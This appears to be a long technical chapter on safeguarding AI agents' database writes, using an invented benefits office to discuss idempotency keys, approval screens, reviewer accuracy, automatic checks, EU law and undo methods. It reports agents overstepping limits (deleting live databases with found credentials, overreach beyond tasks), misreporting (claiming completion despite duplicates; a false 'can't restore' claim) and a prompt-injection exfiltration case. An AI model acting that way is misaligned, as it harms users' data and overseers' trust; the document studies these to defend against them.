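*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate writes in 25,930 runs on simulated services with nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When a write had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated 0.5% of writes. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated 56%. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

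Waiting longer before checking helps if the maximum delay is short and known. When Li varied the delay from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right number of writes in only 84% of runs.

An idempotency key works better because the receiving service can recognise a repeat. The service stores the key with the result, and when the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without acting again. Accepting keys on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% in Li's tests. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for instance by adding "retry1" to it.

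The commit program, not the agent, should therefore create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent, the action, the content and a block of time. If the software recalculates the key after the block ends, the retry gets a new one. Two genuine payments of the same amount within one block could also share a key, and the service would drop one. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the approval record, which avoids both problems because each approval is different and stays the same across retries. A bundle with several outside actions, such as a payment and a letter, needs a separate key for each action.

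### A commit procedure for the office

Only the commit program has the login that can change awards. When the agent reads a case, the staging layer records the values and version returned. When the caseworker approves the bundle, the staging layer stores the approval record and creates the keys. The commit then goes as follows.

1. The program opens a database transaction and locks the case, along with any shared budget the draft would use. Every other program that changes these records has to take the same locks.
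2. It looks up the key for the award change. If it finds the key with the same content, it returns the earlier result and stops. If the content differs, it rejects the request.
3. It confirms that the approval is unused, hasn't expired and hasn't been withdrawn, and that its hash matches the bundle.
4. It tests the listed facts and the version of the benefit rules. If any have changed so that the award is no longer right, it cancels the draft and tells the agent which condition failed and what the current value is.
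5. If the facts hold but the record's version has changed, it checks which fields are different. Unless they are all on the harmless list, it sends the draft back to the caseworker.
6. It changes the award, marks the approval as used, stores the key and releases the letter to the outgoing queue, all in the same transaction.
7. If the program gets no reply from the database, it starts again from step 1 with the same key.
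8. A separate program sends the letter and any payment, each with its own key. If an outside service doesn't accept keys and the result is unclear, a clerk finds out what happened before anyone tries again.

The locks work only if the approvals are in the same database as the awards. If the approvals are in a separate system, a caseworker could withdraw one just after step 3. Santos-Grueiro's solution is to have the approval system issue a short-lived, single-use permit, which the commit program uses up as it writes. A withdrawal may then take effect only when the permit expires, so the office should set permits to expire within a few seconds.

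The information in the step 4 refusal also affects how often models retry an unsafe write. After a harmful change in ShiftGuard, four small models tried to repeat the unsafe write in 48.2% of cases when the refusal contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 1.6% when the refusal included the failed condition and its current value.

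On Tuesday at 9:00, the program reaches step 4 and finds an income of $1,200. It cancels the $665 draft and its letter, and the agent prepares a new bundle for $635. The award stays at $620 until a caseworker approves the new bundle, so the office should put it near the front of the queue.

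## Reviewing drafts before approval

On Tuesday morning, the caseworker in the invented benefits office finds the new bundle for case 4471 in her queue. It would raise the award from $620 to $635 and send the claimant a letter. The commit program can confirm that her approval is still valid when it applies the change, but not that she was right to approve it. Whether she judges the change correctly depends on what the screen shows her, how long she has, and how many other drafts she has read that day.

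### What a reviewer needs to see

If the agent only asked for permission to run `change_award(4471, 635)`, the reviewer could check the case number, but to check the $635 she would have to open the file, look up the rent and income, and work out the award herself. With dozens of drafts waiting, she might trust the agent instead.

Users of coding agents have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

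A more useful screen for case 4471 would include the following.

| What the screen shows | Entry for case 4471 | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new value | $620 a month becomes $635 | The change is too large or goes the wrong way |
| Source of each value | Rent of $900 from the claimant's letter, with the passage highlighted; income of $1,200 from the case record, corrected on Tuesday at 8:30 | The agent misread the letter or used an old income |
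| History of the draft | Replaces a $665 draft that failed because the income had changed | The letter still mentions $665 |
| Consequences of commit | Tonight's payment run uses $635, and the letter goes to the address on file | The address is out of date |
| What the office can't undo | It can't recall the letter, and it would have to reclaim any overpayment | The caseworker gives a risky draft too little time |

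The staging layer should fill in this screen from the office's own records, because the agent's explanation may repeat the mistake that produced the draft. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution, in which a second model checks the coding agent's actions without access to the agent's messages, because those messages could lead it to a bad decision. If the staging layer can't find a source for a value, the screen should leave a visible gap.

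The caseworker also needs more choices than "approve" and "reject". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two kinds of human check in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One asks only for confirmation, and the other hands control to a person who can change the action's parameters or add context. If the caseworker corrects an amount, the software should put her version through the fence as a new draft, because she could also enter a wrong number.

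### How much the screen changes decisions

As with the secret key in the Cordon example, the reason to refuse an action can come from several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask permission to send that file to the auditor.

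Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
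| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two screens showed the same facts, but the final one connected them in a sentence above the buttons, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This seems to have reduced unsafe approvals by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

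Stating the consequence didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. The study didn't test the effect of a wrong statement, which might be worse than none. For the benefits office, the results support showing the sources and the claimant's request on every draft. The case for adding a one-sentence consequence is weaker, but doing so has little downside if the caseworker can open the records behind it.

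Giving reviewers more detail can backfire. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who reviewed a long list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues report that it also raised their false confidence.

### How often people catch errors

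Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts from the company's coding agent. This rate alone doesn't show that users review carelessly, because most of the requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

Anthropic also reports a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and partway through each session the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

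Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic check its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own. A caseworker reviewing a claimant's file may well do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss because her work is also repetitive.

People outside software also approve many actions that nobody asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Some were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 35.3% of these participants let the agent read private messages.

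Fewer requests didn't make people stricter in this study. In another group, a model handled eight routine actions and left ten for the participant, who approved 46.1% of the overreach. But the study took about 11 minutes, so it can't show how people would behave after a full day of requests.

Yan let a third group set standing rules in advance. Such rules save review time only when people choose "always" or "never", but this group chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the decisions therefore came back to them, and they approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about.

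Research on automation found similar behaviour long before language models. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation and gave some of them an automated aid that flagged most events. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias* (2012), a review of mostly medical studies, found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

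Hospitals have long experience with software that interrupts professionals. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts in electronic prescribing. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014) examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 52.6%. Nanji and colleagues, who conducted the study, judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about kidney function.

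The hospital override rates aren't directly comparable to the benefits office's approval rates, because an override means that a clinician ignored a warning, whereas an approval means that a caseworker accepted a proposal. But the allergy result shows that people dismiss warnings when a system interrupts them with ones that are usually irrelevant. The kidney result shows the danger, because clinicians also dismissed warnings they should have heeded.

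Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers in an office where 3% of drafts are wrong may therefore do worse than the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study, where half of the requests were unsafe.

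### Automatic checks before the person

Software doesn't tire, so it should handle every check that it can do reliably. One such check is whether each value in a draft has a source. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system in which a second language model follows a customer-service conversation and tells the agent what the company's policy requires next. Before the second model authorises a write, it has to record where each argument came from, such as a database record or the customer's message. The customer's message isn't a sufficient source for a fact that the company's records hold.

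In the benefits office, the agent could take a new account number from a claimant's letter, but it would have to read her current award from the database. The office could use the recorded source of each value both to enforce this rule and to show the caseworker where the value came from.

On simulated airline, retail and telecoms tasks, PolicyGuide raised the average share that the agent got right in all four attempts from 42% to 62%. The researchers didn't test the source rule separately, so its contribution is unknown. PolicyGuide intercepts the first unauthorised write after each customer message, but if the agent immediately repeats the call, the write goes through, as it did in all 13 cases where the researchers forced a single retry. An office that wants the rule to hold should enforce it with ordinary software, as the fence on `update_bank_details` does for account numbers.

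Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, describe a stricter design for checking the data that determines where trains in Europe may go and how fast. Their company, CLEARSY, writes the requirements as mathematical rules, such as that two beacons in the same group must be at least five metres apart. Software called a solver then tests the data against these rules and reports any violation with an example.

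In the planned design, an engineer describes a change in ordinary language, and a language model proposes an edit to the data. The solver tests the affected rules before the commit, and the engineer confirms the edit. CLEARSY hasn't built this version yet. So far, a model has helped write the rules and the surrounding software, and the solver and human reviewers have checked its work.

In one trial, CLEARSY ran 42 rules on track data with deliberate errors. The data passed 28 rules and failed seven, and each failure matched a planted error. The other seven rules had nothing to test, and the solver reported this separately instead of counting them as passed. The benefits office should do the same, so that "no conflict found" appears only when there was something to check.

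The solver can find only errors that break a written rule. Lecomte and Germain listed 147 rules from the railway specifications. They can test 43 of these with their track data, and had written 22 of those 43. CLEARSY therefore also has an engineer other than the designer review each rule, using a list of reasons to reject it, such as mismatched units.

For awards, the office's equivalent is a program that recalculates the amount from the rent, the income and the current benefit rules. If the result differs from the draft, the program returns the draft to the agent before a person sees it. The caseworker can then concentrate on questions the program can't answer, such as whether the claimant's letter describes a permanent rent increase or a single late fee.

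Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division of work. They ran the monitor behind their approval screen as an automatic gate, which reduced the unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the gate, down from 104 without it. The monitor can return "unknown" when its evidence is incomplete, and they propose sending those cases to a person, along with a list of the missing evidence.

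A person who reviews what an automatic check has passed may add less than the office expects. In Anthropic's test, the check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers had refused only six of those, or about 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked. The commands the check missed were evidently harder for people to catch too, so multiplying the two miss rates as if they were independent would probably underestimate the remaining errors.

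### How much the invented office can review

Suppose a careful review takes four minutes and 3% of the drafts that reach the reviewers are wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 weekly changes would take about 67 hours, which is nearly two full-time jobs. Reviewing only the 200 changes to bank details and awards would take about 13 hours. If the error rate is the same for both kinds of change, the 200 contain six errors and the other 800 contain 24.

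| What people review | Share of errors they catch | Hours a week | Bank and award errors that pass, of 6 | Address and note errors that pass, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 drafts | 80% | 67 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| All 1,000 drafts | 40% | 67 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Only the 200 consequential drafts | 80% | 13 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Only the 200 consequential drafts | 40% | 13 | 3.6 | 24 |

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors as they read more drafts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so the second system may let more dangerous actions through. If the office's reviewers kept catching 80% of errors at any volume, reviewing everything would be the most accurate policy, letting through six errors a week instead of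 about 25. If the extra 800 drafts pushed the catch rate down to 40%, 18 errors would get through, and the number of wrong bank details and awards among them would triple from 1.2 to 3.6.

At an 80% catch rate, staff spend about two hours and 47 minutes for each error they catch, whichever group it comes from. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend stopping a payment to a stranger's account, but too much for catching a wrong address that the agent can restore exactly. Staging only the 200 consequential changes is therefore the better choice for this office, as long as notes that make serious accusations also go to a person.

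Developers who publish their agent set-ups seem to make a similar choice. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36% of published agent loops, mostly before actions that were destructive, financial or external, or that affected live systems.

The 80% figure is an assumption, and the evidence above gives little reason for confidence in it. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, participants refused 76% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. At the testers' rate, about five of the office's six consequential errors would pass review. The office can measure its own rate by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and blocking them from being committed. With 20 such drafts, an observed rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points, so the office would need several months of results to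 detect a gradual decline.

### Sampling, batching and a second reviewer

Sampling suits the 800 addresses and notes that nobody reviews in advance. A clerk can check these changes after they commit because the office can restore the old values. Checking a random 80 of them each week would take the clerk five hours and 20 minutes. The sample would contain about 2.4 of the 24 errors, so it would prevent very little directly, but it would help the office notice a rise in the agent's error rate. If a software update tripled that rate, the weekly sample would contain about seven errors, and the office could pause the agent and search for the rest.

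The office could add a targeted check to the random one. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a cleaning company whose agent files job records. A second agent collects new records in a temporary buffer and looks for duplicates or signs of overwriting. An employee gets a notification and can undo the mistake. This takes less time than approving every record, but it catches only errors the second agent recognises.

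Batching similar drafts lets a caseworker who has just compared ten account numbers with ten letters check the next ten without changing tasks. But a button that approves the whole batch is dangerous. She should decide on each draft separately, unless the changes all follow from a single rule. If new benefit rates alter 3,000 awards at once, she would do better to check the formula, a random sample and the largest changes than to read 3,000 drafts.

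Spreading the 200 consequential drafts over five days gives 40 a day, which take two hours and 40 minutes to review. Forty is below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst, although nobody knows whether the same limit applies to benefits work. The office also needs someone to review drafts every working day before the payment run.

A second reviewer would double the review time for the 200 drafts to about 27 hours. If both people caught 80% of errors independently, only 0.24 errors a week would pass, or about one a month. If they missed the same errors, 1.2 a week would still pass. *Automation bias and errors: are crews better than individuals?* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that two-person crews in a flight simulation were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid hadn't flagged, and to follow its wrong instructions.

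Those crews worked side by side, so separate reviews might work better. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's decision, and ideally shouldn't see the agent's proposal until she has reached her own answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For bank details, the second clerk could read the original letter and type in the account number, and the software could compare it with the draft. This would also catch a number the scanner misread, which the fence would miss.

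The office could reserve second reviews for the riskiest drafts. If 20 of the 200 scored high for severity, reviewing those a second time would add only 80 minutes a week.

### What EU law requires

If the office were in the European Union, the AI Act would probably class an agent that changes awards as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. An agent that only updated addresses might not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks.

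Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve every action. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

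These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Organisations will also need records to show that the oversight works. Lecomte and Germain propose a log that pairs each of the model's proposals with the solver's verdict, partly with Article 14 in mind. The benefits office could add the caseworker's decision, how long she took and whether she caught the planted errors.

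Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European data protection authorities advise that human involvement counts only if it is more than token and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. If a caseworker approved all 200 drafts without reading them, a regulator could treat the awards as fully automated decisions.

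## Undoing a write after it is committed

Some wrong drafts will pass review, so the invented benefits office would commit about one to five wrong bank details or awards a week, depending on how many errors its reviewers catch. How much the office can repair depends largely on what other people and programs have done since the commit.

### Four ways to recover

| Method | What it does | When it works | Example in the office |
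|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a snapshot | Puts back a saved copy of a whole file or database | The copy is complete and older than the error, and nobody has done other work since | A recalculation of every award used the wrong formula ten minutes ago |
| Reverting through version history | Puts back the earlier value of one record | The system keeps old values, the person or agent may write them back, and the record hasn't changed again | The agent entered a wrong address |
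| Merging around later changes | Removes the agent's edit and keeps what others did afterwards | The software has the earlier version, and the edits don't overlap | A colleague has added a paragraph to the agent's case note |
| Compensation | Offsets the effect with a new action | A suitable action exists, and any outside party it depends on cooperates | The office underpaid someone and sends the difference |

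Restoring a snapshot is a poor way to fix one wrong address. If a clerk finds the error on Thursday, restoring Monday's copy would also remove three days of everyone else's work. A snapshot is no help if the agent's login allows it to delete the backup along with the data.

Merging is more precise. The software compares the text before the agent's edit, the text just after it and the current text to separate the agent's changes from later ones, then removes only the agent's. If the agent and a later edit changed the same line, a person has to decide what it should now say.

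### Restoring the old state can destroy later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested three of these approaches on four small text files. An agent edited each file, and in some tests a colleague then edited it. The results were the same for all four files.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
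| Nothing | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

Restoring the whole file always brought back the original text, so it would have had a perfect score on a test that compared only the text before and after. A recovery test also has to check whether legitimate later work survived. The two approaches that stopped left the agent's error in place, but a person could still fix it, whereas the colleague's lost paragraph might exist nowhere else.

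Undoing a write to a database can also destroy later changes. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a table in a SQLite database, and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's write returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also destroyed the new row. When the software checked for later changes before undoing the write, it blocked the deletion.

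Some undo commands also left traces or reversed the wrong thing. Deleting a SQLite table with automatically numbered rows left behind an empty internal table, which is probably harmless. In Git, where a commit is a saved set of changes, the usual undo command worked for an ordinary commit. When the agent had committed during an unfinished merge, the command restored the files but not the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. When a colleague had committed after the agent, going back one step removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

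Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often undo fails. The changes were also made one at a time. But users have reported similar losses. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) cites a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and lost their own changes that were not yet saved to the project's history.

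Any undo button at the benefits office has to specify which change it reverses. If it only undid "the last change" to a case, it could erase a phone number that a clerk corrected after the agent's mistake. An adviser at PwC quoted by IT Brew recommends that scripts create an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation. The office's commit program could save the same information with every write.

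### Sagas pair each step with a compensating step

A task with many steps is harder to undo because some of its steps may already have affected other work. Long database transactions hold resources and keep shorter transactions waiting, so Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Each smaller transaction commits separately, and other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that was completed.

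Suppose the invented office moves a claimant to another district in three steps. It closes her old rent subsidy, reserves $300 from the new district's fund for moving costs, and opens a new subsidy. If the last step fails, the software releases the $300 and then reopens the old subsidy. It undoes the steps in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

*AtomicFaaS* (2026) points out two weaknesses of this method. Other services can see each effect until its compensation runs, and some effects, such as a sent email, can't be compensated. In the example, a payment run between the failure and the repair would find no subsidy and pay the claimant nothing. Releasing the $300 also wouldn't help a grant applicant the office had already refused because the fund looked empty. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls this a "phantom compensation", meaning that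 the software compensates an effect but an outside consequence of it remains.

Agents choose their steps as they go, so a programmer can't write out the whole repair in advance. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that letting the model work out how to undo its own actions is unreliable, because it becomes more likely to make mistakes as failures and retries accumulate in its context.

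Perera and colleagues' software records every tool call in a log outside the agent. Each tool can be paired with one that compensates for it, as when a tool that books a flight is paired with one that cancels it. When a call fails, the software retries it if the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes back through the log and compensates for each action before the ones it depended on. Perera and colleagues report that, on complex tasks in two benchmarks, recovery planned by a language model took at least 1.5 times as much time and as many tokens as this method.

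The software assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. That assumption would be dangerous in the benefits office, where `send_letter` has no compensation because nobody can recall a letter. The office should instead assume that such tools do have side effects and send calls to them to a clerk. It also needs another way to find wrong values that don't make a tool call fail.

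### GoEx and the case for acting first

Reliable undo would let an organisation skip some approvals. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting an agent act and then having a person review the result. They argue mainly that people often find a result easier to judge than the code or command that would produce it. Their prototype, also called GoEx, has an undo function and limits the damage an action can do when undo isn't available.

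GoEx can undo a database change in two ways. With "reversal", a language model writes an opposite command, and the software tries both commands on a small mock database before using them on the real one. With "versioning", the database keeps the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. Only versioning guarantees that the undo will work, but other users may have to wait while the transaction is open.

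To limit damage, GoEx gives an action only the credentials that the request seems to need. A request to send a Slack message would get the key for Slack but not the key for the user's bank. This confines a mistake to Slack, though the agent could still message the wrong person.

The stronger form of undo is a form of staging, because the transaction stays open and nothing is committed until the user decides. Keeping it open for hours would also bring back the delays that Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted to avoid. Only reversal lets the agent commit first, and for reversal GoEx relies on a model to write the undo command.

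Later research gives more reasons to be cautious about reversing writes. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, reversals erased later work. GoEx's tests can't detect this problem because they run on an imitation database with no other users. Patil and colleagues also give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, but Waghmare and Sufi wouldn't accept that for a message to outsiders. Perera and colleagues first look for compensations that a developer has declared, and only then ask a model to find one.

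GoEx also suggested that agents give outside services a transaction identifier, so that the services could find and perhaps roll back everything done under it. This proposal has held up better. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) asks for much the same, noting that after a mistaken payment, the software running an agent has only an idempotency key and a compensating action to work with.

Patil and colleagues compare acting first with tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but say that checking the process may be preferable for an audit report. They don't measure how often their undo works. For the benefits office, acting first is reasonable for the 800 addresses and notes changed each week, if tests confirm that the agent can restore them and a clerk checks a sample. Changes to awards and bank details are more like the audit report, so checking them first may be preferable.

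### Returning an agent to a checkpoint

Many agent products can save a checkpoint of the agent's conversation and progress, then restore it after a crash so that the agent continues from there. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo changes the agent has made in other systems. If the checkpoint was saved before a payment, the restored agent has no record of the payment, even though the bank has recorded it.

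An agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment it has already made. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a transfer through a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. After a restore, the agent wrote a new reference number for the same transfer, so the bank treated it as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The experiment used only one model, Qwen3-32B, but the researchers also found reports of repeated calls or leftover effects for all 12 agent frameworks they examined.

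One proposal is to record every irreversible call outside the agent. If a restored agent requests the same action again, the software would return the recorded result without repeating the action. If the request differs in a way that matters, such as having a different recipient, the software would block it. The proposal doesn't include a working implementation, and the system would rely on a language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing.

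The benefits office already has a simpler protection because its idempotency keys come from the approval records rather than from the agent. The office's database must keep its record of used approvals and keys even when the agent is rolled back to an earlier state. Restoring an old snapshot of that database would bring the problem back.

After a restore, the agent can also repeat the original mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A language model judged that returning to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, it judged that the agents would have repeated the error because the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule. These numbers are only a rough guide, because they rely on a model's judgement and none of the runs changed an outside system. Still,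 the office should find out why a draft was wrong before it restarts the agent on the same case.

### How well recovery works in practice

Few researchers have built ways to roll back an agent's changes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, about 6%. That count combines three abilities: restoring the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on an outside system. Ding and colleagues think the figure is almost certainly too high for the third, which matters most for records. However, many of the works are about storing and retrieving information, where there was little reason to include rollback, and the survey doesn't measure what commercial products offer.

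Hapuarachchi searched public sources on 38 agent products and frameworks and found 128 reports of people relying on a recovery feature. The run recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54, recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in ten. Rolling back the agent's own changes led to full recovery in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27. None of the 38 offered a way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems.

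These aren't failure rates, because most of the reports were bug reports and people rarely file one when undo works. Language models also classified the reports initially, and Hapuarachchi then checked the classifications. The reports about logs were more encouraging. Of 25 attempts to recover using a log, seven succeeded fully and none failed outright, because the log helped people find out what had happened and repair it themselves.

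People may also give up on data they could recover. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, wrote that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a database without permission. The agent told him he couldn't restore it. A Replit spokesperson later told IT Brew that the agent had been wrong and that saved checkpoints had reversed the deletion. Replit then had the agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions.

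This account of the recovery comes from Replit, which had an interest in showing that the damage was temporary. Still, the agent's mistaken answer could have made things worse if it had led Lemkin to start again and overwrite what remained. After an agent makes a serious error, its operators should stop it and follow a written recovery procedure that they have already tested. They should not rely on the agent's opinion about what is recoverable, because that is also a model output and can be wrong.

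### Reversing a bank change before and after the payment run

Suppose a scanner in the invented office misreads letter L-902, and the archived text contains account 30417725 instead of 30417752. The agent copies the wrong number, the fence allows it because it appears in the archived text, and a caseworker approves it without checking the paper letter. At 10:00 the commit program replaces the claimant's old account, 22860194, with the wrong one. Her $635 payment is due that night.

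At 15:00 a clerk compares the paper letter with the record and notices the error. She puts a hold on the payment, then reverses the change with a commit guard:

```sql
UPDATE cases SET account = '22860194'
WHERE case_id = 4471 AND account = '30417725'
```

A conditional reversal changes nothing if a colleague has already corrected the number. Waghmare and Sufi tested one in SQLite. It restored the old value when only another row had changed since the write, and left the record alone when someone had changed the same row.

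The claimant wrote because she had changed banks, though, so she may have closed the old account. The clerk therefore has to enter 30417752 from the paper letter and have a second clerk check it before releasing the hold. The fence would block the agent from making this correction, because the number isn't in the archived text and the change would be the second within 30 days. If no one outside the office has seen or used the wrong number, the repair is then complete.

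If nobody notices the error until the next morning, the payment run has already sent $635 to the wrong account. Correcting the record protects next month's payment but doesn't recover the $635.

1. It finds out what happened to the payment. If the wrong account doesn't exist, the bank may return the money and the payment system may send it again automatically. A replacement payment would then pay the claimant twice.
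2. If the money has reached a stranger, the office pays the claimant $635 straight away, with a new approval and a new idempotency key. It asks the bank or the recipient to return the first payment. Until that happens, the office has spent $1,270 on a $635 award.
3. It uses the commit log to find every payment file, letter and report that copied the wrong number, and corrects each one.
4. It asks the claimant whether the delay cost her anything. If her landlord charged a $40 late fee, the replacement payment doesn't cover it.

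Some of the harm may be permanent, because the stranger may keep the money and may have learned from the payment reference that the claimant receives benefits. The office should therefore check each day's committed bank changes against the paper letters before the payment run, when a wrong number still takes only a few minutes to fix.

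## Finding uncovered write paths and estimating the harm that remains

Fences, staging and commit guards limit harm only from writes that pass through them, and an agent that finds a database password can bypass all three. The hypothetical benefits office therefore has to search for other ways to change its records before it can estimate how much harm remains.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

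In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customers. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Its hosting company, Railway, published a statement by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts give the following sequence of events.

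1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. (Engineers call this a "staging" environment, which has nothing to do with write staging.) A credential didn't match, and the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database's files.
2. It looked for a credential that would let it do this and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
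3. The token also permitted every other operation on the account, including deleting volumes that held live data.
4. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway's programming interface (API) carried it out immediately. The volume held the live database.
5. The volume's backups disappeared from Crane's view as well. The newest copy he could find was three months old.

Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in the test and live environments.

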